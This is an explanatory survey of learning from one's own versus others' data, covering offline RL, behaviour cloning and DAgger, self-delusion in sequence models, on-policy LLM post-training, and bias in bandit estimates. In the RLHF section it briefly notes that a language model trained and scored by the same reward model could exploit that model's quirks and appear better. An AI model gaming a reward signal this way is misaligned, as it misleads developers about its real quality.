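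The offline agents usually did worse. In a maze, the acting agent's final route ran through places it had visited a median of 650 times. The two offline agents' routes ran through places the acting agent had visited a median of 54.5 and 37 times, and neither reached the goal. A policy trained inside a model drifts towards places where the model wrongly predicts a reward. The acting agent goes to those places, finds no reward, and corrects the model, but the offline agents never get that correction. An offline agent given the acting agent's world model still did clearly worse on some tasks, so the policy has gaps as well as the model.

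Training only on expert data, taken from the second half of the acting agent's record, when it was more skilled, made things worse. A skilled agent follows a few good routes, so its data seldom includes what happens off them. Data from an agent that sought out what its world model could not predict was much more useful, and offline agents trained on it generally outperformed the exploring agent that collected it. On two hard tasks, however, making a four-legged robot run and moving objects with a robot arm, purely exploratory data did much worse than data from an agent pursuing the task, because so much of the exploratory data was irrelevant. Rewarding the data collector for both exploration and task progress could work better than rewarding either alone, but the right balance varied by task.

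Offline agents also recovered to about the acting agent's level when they collected an extra 10% of data themselves. An adaptive version collected more data only when the world model's error on the agent's own test runs was at least 35% higher than its error on the recorded data. It reached similar performance with extra data averaging 5.67% of the original dataset across the 31 tasks. That figure excludes the test runs, four episodes every 5,000 steps, so the agent's total interaction was higher.

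### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of offline learning, trains a policy to copy what an expert did in each recorded state, without using rewards. It doesn't estimate Q-values, so it can't overestimate them, but the policy can still reach states that the expert never visited.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how mistakes can compound when a learner is trained on an expert's data. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. One mistake may take it to an unfamiliar state, and it may then get every later step wrong too. In a run of T steps, a mistake at step t can therefore lead to up to T − t further mistakes, and the expected total can grow with εT² instead of εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand and no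 recovery from a first mistake, the learner averages about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if it recovered at once.

They demonstrated this with a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A simple controller learned to steer from the screen image by imitating a human driver. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The learner therefore never saw what to do when standing right next to an obstacle, and it often got stuck there.

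Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep whichever policy does best in testing.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about a thousand examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger also clearly outperformed training on the expert's play alone in *Super Mario Bros.* In reading handwritten words one letter at a time, it raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Mistakes did little harm to later predictions in that task, because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the input for the next one.

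Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost over the expert is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also requires an expert to be available throughout training, and it lets a half-trained policy act, which is riskier in a real car than in a kart-racing game.

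*RECALL* fine-tuned a robot's control model on demonstrations that started either from uncertain states or from the beginning of tasks. A separate program predicted when the robot needed help, and an expert then demonstrated the rest of the task from that point. *RECALL* tested each version in 500 simulated runs.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original data only | 59.8% |
| Original data plus demonstrations from the start of tasks | 60.2% |
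| Original data plus demonstrations from states where the robot needed help | 72.4% |
| Demonstrations from states where the robot needed help, without the original data | 28.4% |

Only the well-placed demonstrations made a detectable difference. The last row shows that a dataset of only difficult moments is too narrow, because the model loses abilities it had before. The advantage of well-placed demonstrations also depended on how the experimenters rescaled inputs and movements. When they used statistics from the original data instead of the combined data, the success rates were 61.6% and 60.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also chose the best-scoring stage of training from the same test runs that produced the reported success rates, which makes every trained version look somewhat better than it is. All the tests were in simulation, where the experimenters could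 reset the robot to the exact moment it needed help.

### When copying is enough

More recent theory suggests that the growth with T² is less general than it seemed. The older argument starts from a given error rate per step and bounds the loss it could cause. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analyze how much reward the learner loses after training on n demonstrations.

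Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the expert's. Until the learner first departs from the expert, the two visit the same states. The chance of a departure at some point in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. The learner's expected loss is at most that chance times R, the largest total reward available in an episode. If the learner chooses the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability, then with probability 1 − δ its loss is at most

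8R · ln(2N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of policies on the list. The length of the episode does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. (If every step brings a reward, R itself grows with the length, so the total loss grows in proportion to T but not to T².)

Foster and colleagues also prove that when a policy uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural networks do, no method that queries the expert can improve on this in general without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the share of available reward lost did not grow with the length of the task.

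This doesn't contradict the kart and *Mario* results, because neither game meets the assumptions. A simple linear rule almost certainly can't reproduce a human driver's steering, and the planning program in *Mario* could see the game's internal state, which the learner could not. When the list does not contain the expert's policy, more of the expert's data may not bring the learner closer to that policy in the states where the learner goes wrong. Foster and colleagues say that querying an expert probably has practical benefits and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

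The argument also requires a learner that can match the expert exactly. With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the learner is always slightly off, starting at the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the expert's and the learner's policies are both simple, these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in seemingly harmless systems. An error that grows by 10% per step, for instance, is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. If the system may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth without further interaction. But plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread out enough.

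Copying an expert looks safest when actions come from a fixed list, the learner sees what the expert saw, and the model is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. Generating text is closer to this case than controlling a robot arm is.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learner can also go wrong if the expert knew something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this misleads sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record from the items before it.

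Suppose a patient has infection A or infection B, with equal probability. Each day a doctor looks at a scan and gives the right drug for the infection nine times in ten. The records list the drugs and the patient's progress but not the scans. A model trained on such records correctly learns that when the doctor gave drug A, the patient probably had infection A.

The model now takes the doctor's place, without access to the scan, and picks drug A at random. Its choice doesn't depend on the infection, so the probability of infection A is still 50%. But the model has learned to predict each item in a record from the items before it, and patients prescribed drug A in the doctor's records had a 90% chance of having infection A.

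Suppose that a patient fails to improve overnight with probability 40% on the right drug and 80% on the wrong one. If the model gives drug A and the patient does not improve, the probability of infection A should fall to 33%, but the model puts it at 82%. It gives drug A again, and again the patient does not improve. The correct probability is now 20%, but the model's estimate is 95%. The model has become more confident after two failures because it treats each of its own prescriptions as another doctor's opinion that the patient has infection A.

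In symbols, if θ is the unknown fact, the correct belief after a series of actions a and observations o is proportional to

P(θ) × the product of P(oₜ | θ, aₜ, earlier events).

The deluded model also multiplies by P(aₜ | θ, earlier events) at every step. This factor is correct for the doctor's actions, which the scan influenced, but not for the model's own. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which means leaving the factor out for them. They show that a model can learn to do this if the training signal for its own actions is what the expert would have done in its place. DAgger collects the same kind of signal, so querying the expert can fix both problems.

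The extra factor does no harm if the record contains everything that influenced the expert, because the expert's action then adds no information about θ to the earlier entries. Before training on a record, a designer should therefore ask what the people or programs that made it could see that the learner can't.

### Learning to experiment by watching

*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner can pick up how to experiment from records of another agent's experiments, without ever acting during training. Learning from another agent's data is therefore not always as poor a substitute for acting as it has looked so far.

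In the simpler tests, an agent faces several variables with unknown causal links between them. It first has a chance to change variables and watch what happens, and then has to pursue a goal. The learner is trained only to imitate recordings of an expert that does this well. When it later acts for itself, it can discover and use causal links that never occurred in the training data, because it has learned to test first and then act on the result. The results were similar in a more complex environment when the training data included explanations in words. Language models trained only to predict text could also apply such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations in the prompt.

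The observer in the tandem experiments failed because its policy chose each action from the recent screen images, and nothing it experienced during a test could change its estimates. Lampinen and colleagues' learner uses what it has seen in an episode to make later choices, so it can correct itself while it acts. Self-delusion is also less of a threat if the expert starts out ignorant and the data show what it finds out, since they then include the reasons for its choices.

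The result still depends on what the training data contain. Demonstrations by experts who already know the answer include no experiments for the learner to copy. The learner must also be able to intervene once it is deployed. Lampinen and colleagues show that passive training can produce an agent that explores, but they do not show that passive training can replace exploration.

### When the learner can't act freely

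A hospital or a lender often can't let an untrained policy act. The policy's designers can make it cautious about what the existing data doesn't show, obtain better data, or allow a small amount of new interaction.

A cautious learner is usually pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, subtracting the exploration bonus that an optimistic rule would add. Suppose one option succeeded in 600 of 1,000 recorded trials and another in 4 of 5. UCB1 would add its bonus to each average and choose the second option. Subtracting the bonus instead gives scores of 0.48 and −0.86, so a pessimistic rule chooses the first. Because an offline learner won't find out that it was wrong, it should prefer errors that keep it close to the data.

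*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the main conservative methods for learning from recorded data. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions, some lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and others penalise the policy for entering situations where a world model's predictions are uncertain. All of them limit how far the new policy can improve on the recorded behaviour.

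Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism has another drawback when the policy will go on learning after release. Training may push the probability of an untested action so close to zero that the policy never tries it later, even if it would have turned out well. They suggest keeping a range of environments consistent with the recorded data, and training a policy with a memory to do well on average across them. Such a policy experiments when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss, as in the Bellman equation over beliefs. Theirs is a position paper, and they say that most work on such adaptability has used bandit-like problems or simple modifications of existing tasks. Their distinction is still useful, because a policy that will never change after release needs more pessimism than one that can learn from its mistakes.

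If the designers can influence how others collect the data, wider coverage is a more direct remedy. The experiments above support collecting records in which the acting agent sometimes takes actions it doesn't consider best, and in which experts show both how to avoid mistakes and how to recover from them. Coverage also matters when adding new data to old. In *RECALL*, when the experimenters combined new demonstrations with old data from all ten test tasks, the robot succeeded 90.0% of the time on the five tasks without new demonstrations. When they kept old data only for the tasks that needed work, the success rate on those five tasks fell to 83.6%.

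The remaining option is to let the learner collect a small amount of its own data. The tandem and world-model experiments suggest that much of the gap can be removed when even 5% to 20% of the training data is the learner's own, though these figures come from games and simulated robots. This data helps most where the new policy and the old one disagree. For a lender with a new scoring rule, these cases are the applicants that the old rule refused and the new one would accept. The new rule is likely to overrate some of them. Making a limited number of loans to this group would show the lender how far to trust the new rule before applying it to everyone.

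## Choosing whose responses to train a language model on

A lender has to make loans to get data on its own choices. A language model needs only some computing time to generate responses, although someone or something still has to judge them. Developers can therefore choose whether to train a model on its own responses or on those of people and other models.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sequential decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The reward usually comes only at the end, as a mark for a correct answer or a rating of the whole response. The developer can tell what text each choice of token leads to, but sees a reward only for responses that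 somebody has written and judged.

### Where the responses can come from

After a model has learned to predict a large body of text, developers train it further on responses to prompts.

- People or other models can write the responses. In supervised fine-tuning, training raises the probability of each token in a given response, given the tokens before it. This can teach the model things it would almost never write by itself. But as with any behaviour cloning, the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.
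- The model can write a fixed batch before training starts. These data are on-policy at first and become less so as the model changes, so they contain none of the mistakes that it picks up along the way.
- The model can write new responses throughout training. The data then follow the model to whatever it is currently getting wrong, but they never contain anything that it doesn't write.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes off-policy from on-policy training by who wrote the responses. Whether the dataset is fixed is a separate question, and work on human preferences mostly uses "offline" for training on a fixed dataset and "online" for training on fresh responses.

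### Learning preferences with fewer labels

Many prompts have no single correct answer, so developers show raters two responses and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices. If it gives the responses scores R₁ and R₂, it predicts that raters will choose the first with probability e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

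Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much the source of the responses matters. The team, at Google DeepMind, used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. Each prompt produced one choice between two responses, and the prompts came in batches of 64. They compared four methods:

- Offline: the starting model writes all the responses. A reward model learns from all the choices, and only then does the language model train.
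- Periodic: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the team trains new reward and language models on all the choices so far. The new language model writes the next responses.
- Online: both models update after every batch. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
- Information-directed: this works like the online method, except that the reward model's uncertainty determines which two of the 16 responses the rater compares.

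Asghari and colleagues measured that uncertainty by adding 100 small networks to the reward model. Each includes a fixed random part, as in the approach that Diaz-Bone and colleagues improved, so the networks can disagree where there are few data. Together they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses, every network predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one response to the other. The rater then sees the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

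This measure separates uncertainty that more data could reduce from randomness in the rater's choice. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and seeing the rater's choice would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. For one prompt, which asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

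This method selects only for information, among responses the current model already tends to write, whereas the information-directed sampling rule described earlier weighs information against regret.

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's performance with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold reduction comes from choosing informative pairs, since the periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one. Earlier versions of the online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

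They also project a thousandfold saving, with a million choices matching a billion offline ones, by extrapolating from curves fitted to at most 200,000 choices. Together with the tenfold saving at 20,000, the projection implies that the number of offline choices needed grows roughly as the number of information-directed choices raised to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

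A reward model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, took the place of human raters. The same reward model then scored the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit one of its quirks would have counted as better. The tenfold figure is good evidence about how fast each method learns a complicated set of preferences, but we don't yet know how much of the difference would remain with human raters, who may be less consistent.

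### Why fresh responses help

In an earlier comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to find the cause. They used smaller models, mostly with 770 million parameters, and again simulated the raters with a larger model. Both methods started from the same preference data. The offline method trained the language model directly on those data, while the online method used them to train a preference model, which then judged new responses. The online method therefore had no extra labels from the simulated raters.

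Both kinds of training move a model away from where it started. Tang and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence, which also appears in Lai and Robbins's bound. For two models P and Q, it is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over responses y sampled from P. With both methods, quality first rose with distance and then fell, as the model began to exploit errors in what it had learned about preferences. The online method generally did better at the same distance, and its best results were better on all four tasks. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for this advantage.

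| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on everything the online run produced, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on one task |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline models are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare models as judges and as writers | Offline models judged the original pairs better but wrote worse |
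| The usual loss function is at fault | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | The gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The models are too small | Use models with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test resembles the tandem experiments with Atari games, but here both learners started from the same weights. Without shuffling, the offline learner would have repeated the online run step by step. Shuffling keeps every response and changes only when the model trains on it, which may be long before or after the point in training when the model was likely to write it. Shuffling did harm only when there was a lot of it.

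Coverage still explains part of the gap. When the models trained only on preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data. With larger models, the shuffled data also came closer to matching fresh data on two of three tasks. For developers who must use a fixed dataset, the most effective change was to include at least one response from the starting model in each pair, which helped more than including excellent responses that the model would never have written.

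### Forgetting what the model already knew

Training a model on a new task can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Two papers from 2025 found that a model forgets less when it trains on its own responses.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings. With reinforcement learning on fresh responses, the models improved at the new task and kept nearly all of their other abilities. With supervised training, they reached similar scores only by losing more of those abilities.

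One experiment compared four training methods on science questions to find out what affects forgetting. Two methods used the model's own responses and two used responses from outside sources. In each pair, one method also had the model learn from wrong answers, which made little difference to forgetting. The model forgot less with both methods that used its own responses than with the two that used outside ones.

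Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model training on its own responses finds a solution close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C are both correct. If training keeps only the correct samples, the model moves towards answering B 75% of the time and C 25%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. If the model instead copies somebody who always answers C, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both new distributions contain only correct answers, but copying requires a much larger change. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, filtering gives the one closest to the original.

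They then checked whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a toy task where each image of a digit had several correct labels, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for language models it explained 71%. (These figures average over the old model's answers, while the theorem averages over the new model's. The theorem's version explained 93% in the toy task.) Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting in the toy task than reinforcement learning did. The choice of training responses therefore protects the model, and reinforcement learning is one way to get suitable ones.

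*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences. In its supervised runs, the models learned from correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives the change in percentage points on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
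|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

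Chen and colleagues also trained the model on a fixed batch of correct responses that it had written before training, and it still forgot a great deal. When it wrote a new batch at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing and matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the target task. The responses therefore don't have to come from the latest version of the model, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm.

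The explanation based on KL divergence is less well established than the effect itself. Chen and colleagues report that the relation doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats KL divergence as an incomplete predictor. It finds that networks learn a new task faster with supervised training, but that this training disrupts more of their existing internal circuits.

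Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) have since challenged the effect too. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they reran the worst case in the table above, Llama on general knowledge, with different settings for supervised training. The model gained as much as with reinforcement learning and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate (smaller steps at each update) and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved about 9 points on older abilities. Developers who choose settings only by the score on the new task will often pick ones that cause heavy forgetting.

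So the large losses in the table came mostly from the settings. Fresh responses may still have an advantage, because *RL's Razor* also compared many settings and found a gap. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method tolerated a wider range of settings than supervised training, though it also needed tuning to avoid forgetting. A developer who can't test old abilities after every run has more reason to use the model's own responses.

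Learning rates also complicate a study of preferences in several languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model trained on English preferences picked a good and a bad response from each set, and the language model learned to favour the good one. Training on these pairs helped in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. The largest gain from pairs written by a different model was 1.7 points.

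Most changes were much smaller than these maxima, under 2 points in either direction. When the model trained on seven languages together, its average gain was about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the other model's. The other model was also only a third as large, so its responses may have been worse. Supervised training on translated outside responses lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's scores by up to 9.9 points, but its learning rate was forty times that of the preference training.

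The same study found no benefit from fresh responses over a fixed batch on the Danish tasks. It used fewer responses per prompt, and its reward model was never trained on the new ones. In Asghari and colleagues' online methods, the reward model received new choices after every batch. Tang and colleagues' preference model stayed fixed, and its accuracy fell as the language model moved away from the data the preference model was trained on. Fresh responses are most useful if the judgments of them stay accurate.

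### What a model can't learn from its own samples

A model that trains only on its own responses can't reinforce an answer it never gives. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. If all the responses are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, but if it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is only 1.6%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore give no signal.

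Training can also make this worse, because as the model becomes more likely to repeat what has worked, it tries fewer alternatives. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for one and lowers it to zero for the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

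*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a mild version of this pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised success on a single try by 2.1 points, but the share of problems solved within 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sixteen responses to a problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterwards, when the model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". Although its wording varied less, the trained model solved more of the problems within 16 tries than the original did (40% compared with 30%).

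Yang and colleagues list several ways developers can keep responses varied: sampling at a higher temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more likely), rewarding randomness, giving bonuses for novelty, searching a tree of possible continuations, and ordering problems by difficulty. Raising the temperature adds undirected randomness, as epsilon-greedy does.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

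Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is whether the trained model solves problems that the original model can't solve even in many tries.

Some results suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model little that is new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and solved after it. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 tries. But the paper found that much longer training brought modest real gains in reasoning.

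Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the original model's token choices had to change to recover the trained model's improvement. They let the original model write, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

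The combined system also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, making the original model favour its most likely responses more strongly did not consistently improve results on these problems. Training had changed a small number of decisions, and the original model could make most of the others.

The strongest opposing result comes from tasks in which a model acts over many steps. In *KARL* (2026), the trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the original's best of 16. That is a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original could never have found the same solutions.

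The argument is partly about what counts as "new". A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so with enough tries it could in principle write any solution. "New" therefore has to mean "out of reach within some number of tries", and what counts as new can change with that number. Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they don't show how far long training can take a large model.

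For someone building a system, the number of tries it will get in use matters more. An assistant that answers once benefits from reliability even if it loses some variety. A system that writes hundreds of candidate programs and tests them all may do better with a model whose outputs vary more.

### Adding outside demonstrations

If a model never solves a problem, it can learn from someone else's solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which surveys the dispute, reports that learning from a stronger model's responses increases the number of problems a model can solve when given many tries. Zhao and colleagues therefore think that training on outside responses makes a model able to produce a useful behaviour, and that training on its own responses then makes the behaviour reliable. Developers often train models in that order.

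A model can also learn from a demonstration without copying it, by training on its own responses. In self-distillation fine-tuning, which Joshi and colleagues compared with supervised training, the model writes a response to a prompt. A second copy of the model is given both the prompt and the demonstration, and computes probabilities for each next token along that response. The first copy then trains to match those probabilities. This can work only if the model is good enough to make use of a demonstration it is given. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

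A developer who has to use supervised training can mix in some of the model's own earlier responses. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while replaying responses each model had written itself. In the hardest case, the average loss in performance on earlier tasks fell from 13.93 points to 0.65 with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 with a budget of 1%.

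A test that takes little compute can help the developer choose between these methods. Before training, the developer can sample perhaps 64 responses to each prompt and count the correct ones. Prompts with a mixture of right and wrong responses suit reinforcement learning. Prompts with no correct responses need demonstrations, or easier problems that lead up to them. If every response is correct, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so training on the prompt wastes compute. Repeating the count during training will show whether the model is losing solutions that it used to find.

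### Exploring within a single task

A language model can also learn within a conversation, without changes to its weights, because its earlier actions and their results are part of the text it uses to choose its next action. Early tests found that language models explored too little in this setting, but those models are now several generations old.

Dong, Ye and colleagues later showed, in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), that even small models can learn unstated rules by playing. They had models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters play two text games without telling them the rules. In one, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in the other it pushes a box to a target. After each move the game described what had happened, for instance that the player had hit a wall.

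The model then read through its games, adding general lessons to its notes after each one. Its success rate rose as the notes grew, but levelled off as they filled the space available. Dong and colleagues then trained the model to act without the notes as it would have acted with them, again using its own responses. The improved model played more games and wrote new notes. Success kept rising over successive rounds, and by the third round one model used only about 70% as much text per move. Lessons worked much better than raw records of the games, and notes worked better when they came from the same model that would learn from them.

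This shows that models can learn from experience, but not that they explore well. The learning is closer to passive than to active, because the method doesn't reward informative moves. A wrong note that a move always fails may therefore persist, and training will then build the mistake into the model's weights.

The simulation check for incomplete learning also works for language models. A developer can describe Robbins's two coins in a prompt, let the model choose a coin for each of a few hundred tosses, and count the runs in which it stops choosing the better coin for good. Thompson sampling on the same coins provides a baseline.

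## Estimating effects from data the policy chose

A shop has run an exploring policy for a month, and its owner wants to know how often each offer succeeds. The obvious estimate, each offer's average result, is misleading because the policy used earlier results to decide how many times to try each offer.

### One option, two trials

A policy tries an option that succeeds half the time, and tries it a second time only if the first trial succeeds. Half the time the first trial fails, and the average is 0. A quarter of the time both trials succeed, and the average is 1. In the remaining quarter, a success and then a failure give an average of 0.5. The expected average is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is below the true rate of 0.5.

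Each trial was fair. If a thousand shops ran this test, they would record about 750 successes in 1,500 trials, and pooling the trials would give the right answer, 0.5. But a single shop has only its own record, and the mean of the shops' separate averages would still be about 0.375, because a record that stopped after one failure counts as much as a record of two trials.

If the policy also retries with probability 0.2 after a failure, the expected average rises only to 0.40, but a correction becomes possible. We can divide the second result by its propensity, and count it as zero if the second trial didn't happen. After a success, the propensity is 1, so this value averages 0.5. After a failure, the second trial happens with probability 0.2 and a success counts as 1/0.2 = 5, so the value again averages 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. The mean of the first result and this weighted second result is therefore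 an unbiased estimate.

| What happens | Probability | Ordinary average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, then failure | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure, no retry | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.40 | 0.50 |

One time in twenty, the weighted estimate is 2.5, which is impossible for a success rate. The weighted estimate has a variance of 0.375, compared with 0.165 for the ordinary average. The ordinary average also has a squared bias of 0.01, but its mean squared error is still less than half that of the weighted estimate. Weighting is more useful with many trials, when its variance is smaller.

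If the policy never retries after a failure, the propensity for retrying is zero there, and no weight can make up for the missing trial. An estimate that is right on average for every possible success rate must then ignore the second trial and count a first failure as 0 and a first success as 1.

### Which way the bias goes

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the expected value of an option's average result is never above its true mean if the policy meets two conditions. The first, "Exploit", is that if the policy would pick an option given a low average, it would also pick it given a higher average from the same number of trials. The second is that when the policy doesn't pick an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and some UCB policies meet both conditions, and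 with only two options "Exploit" is enough. The bias is zero only if an option's own results don't affect how often the policy tries it.

The cause is the same asymmetry as in passive learning. If an option's early results are better than its true average, further trials pull the estimate back towards the truth, but if they are worse, the policy tries the option less often and the estimate gets less correction.

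The best option can have a larger bias than a worse one. Suppose a player tosses each of two coins once, then gives a third toss to the one that did better, choosing coin 1 if they tie. If the coins land heads with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the biases of their observed averages are −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ and −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁). When μ₁ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 0.5, the expected averages are 0.54 and 0.45, which are too low by 0.06 and 0.05.

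The theorem covers an option and a finishing time that the analyst fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that other choices can push the average up. They give an exact formula,

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N],

where N is the number of trials of the option. In the two-trial example without retries, the covariance is 0.1875 and E[N] is 1.5, which gives the bias of −0.125 found above.

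Stopping when results look good makes the covariance negative and the bias positive. If an experimenter tosses a fair coin until the first head, the expected proportion of heads is 0.69. Choosing the best-performing option also inflates the estimate. If an experimenter tosses two fair coins once each and reports the better result, the expected report is 0.75. A real experiment may combine all these effects. Shin and colleagues prove that for one UCB algorithm, lil' UCB, the net bias is positive when the algorithm decides when to stop and the analyst studies the option it picked. A shop that launches its winning offer may therefore earn less than the average in its log, even though adaptive sampling by itself biases averages downward.

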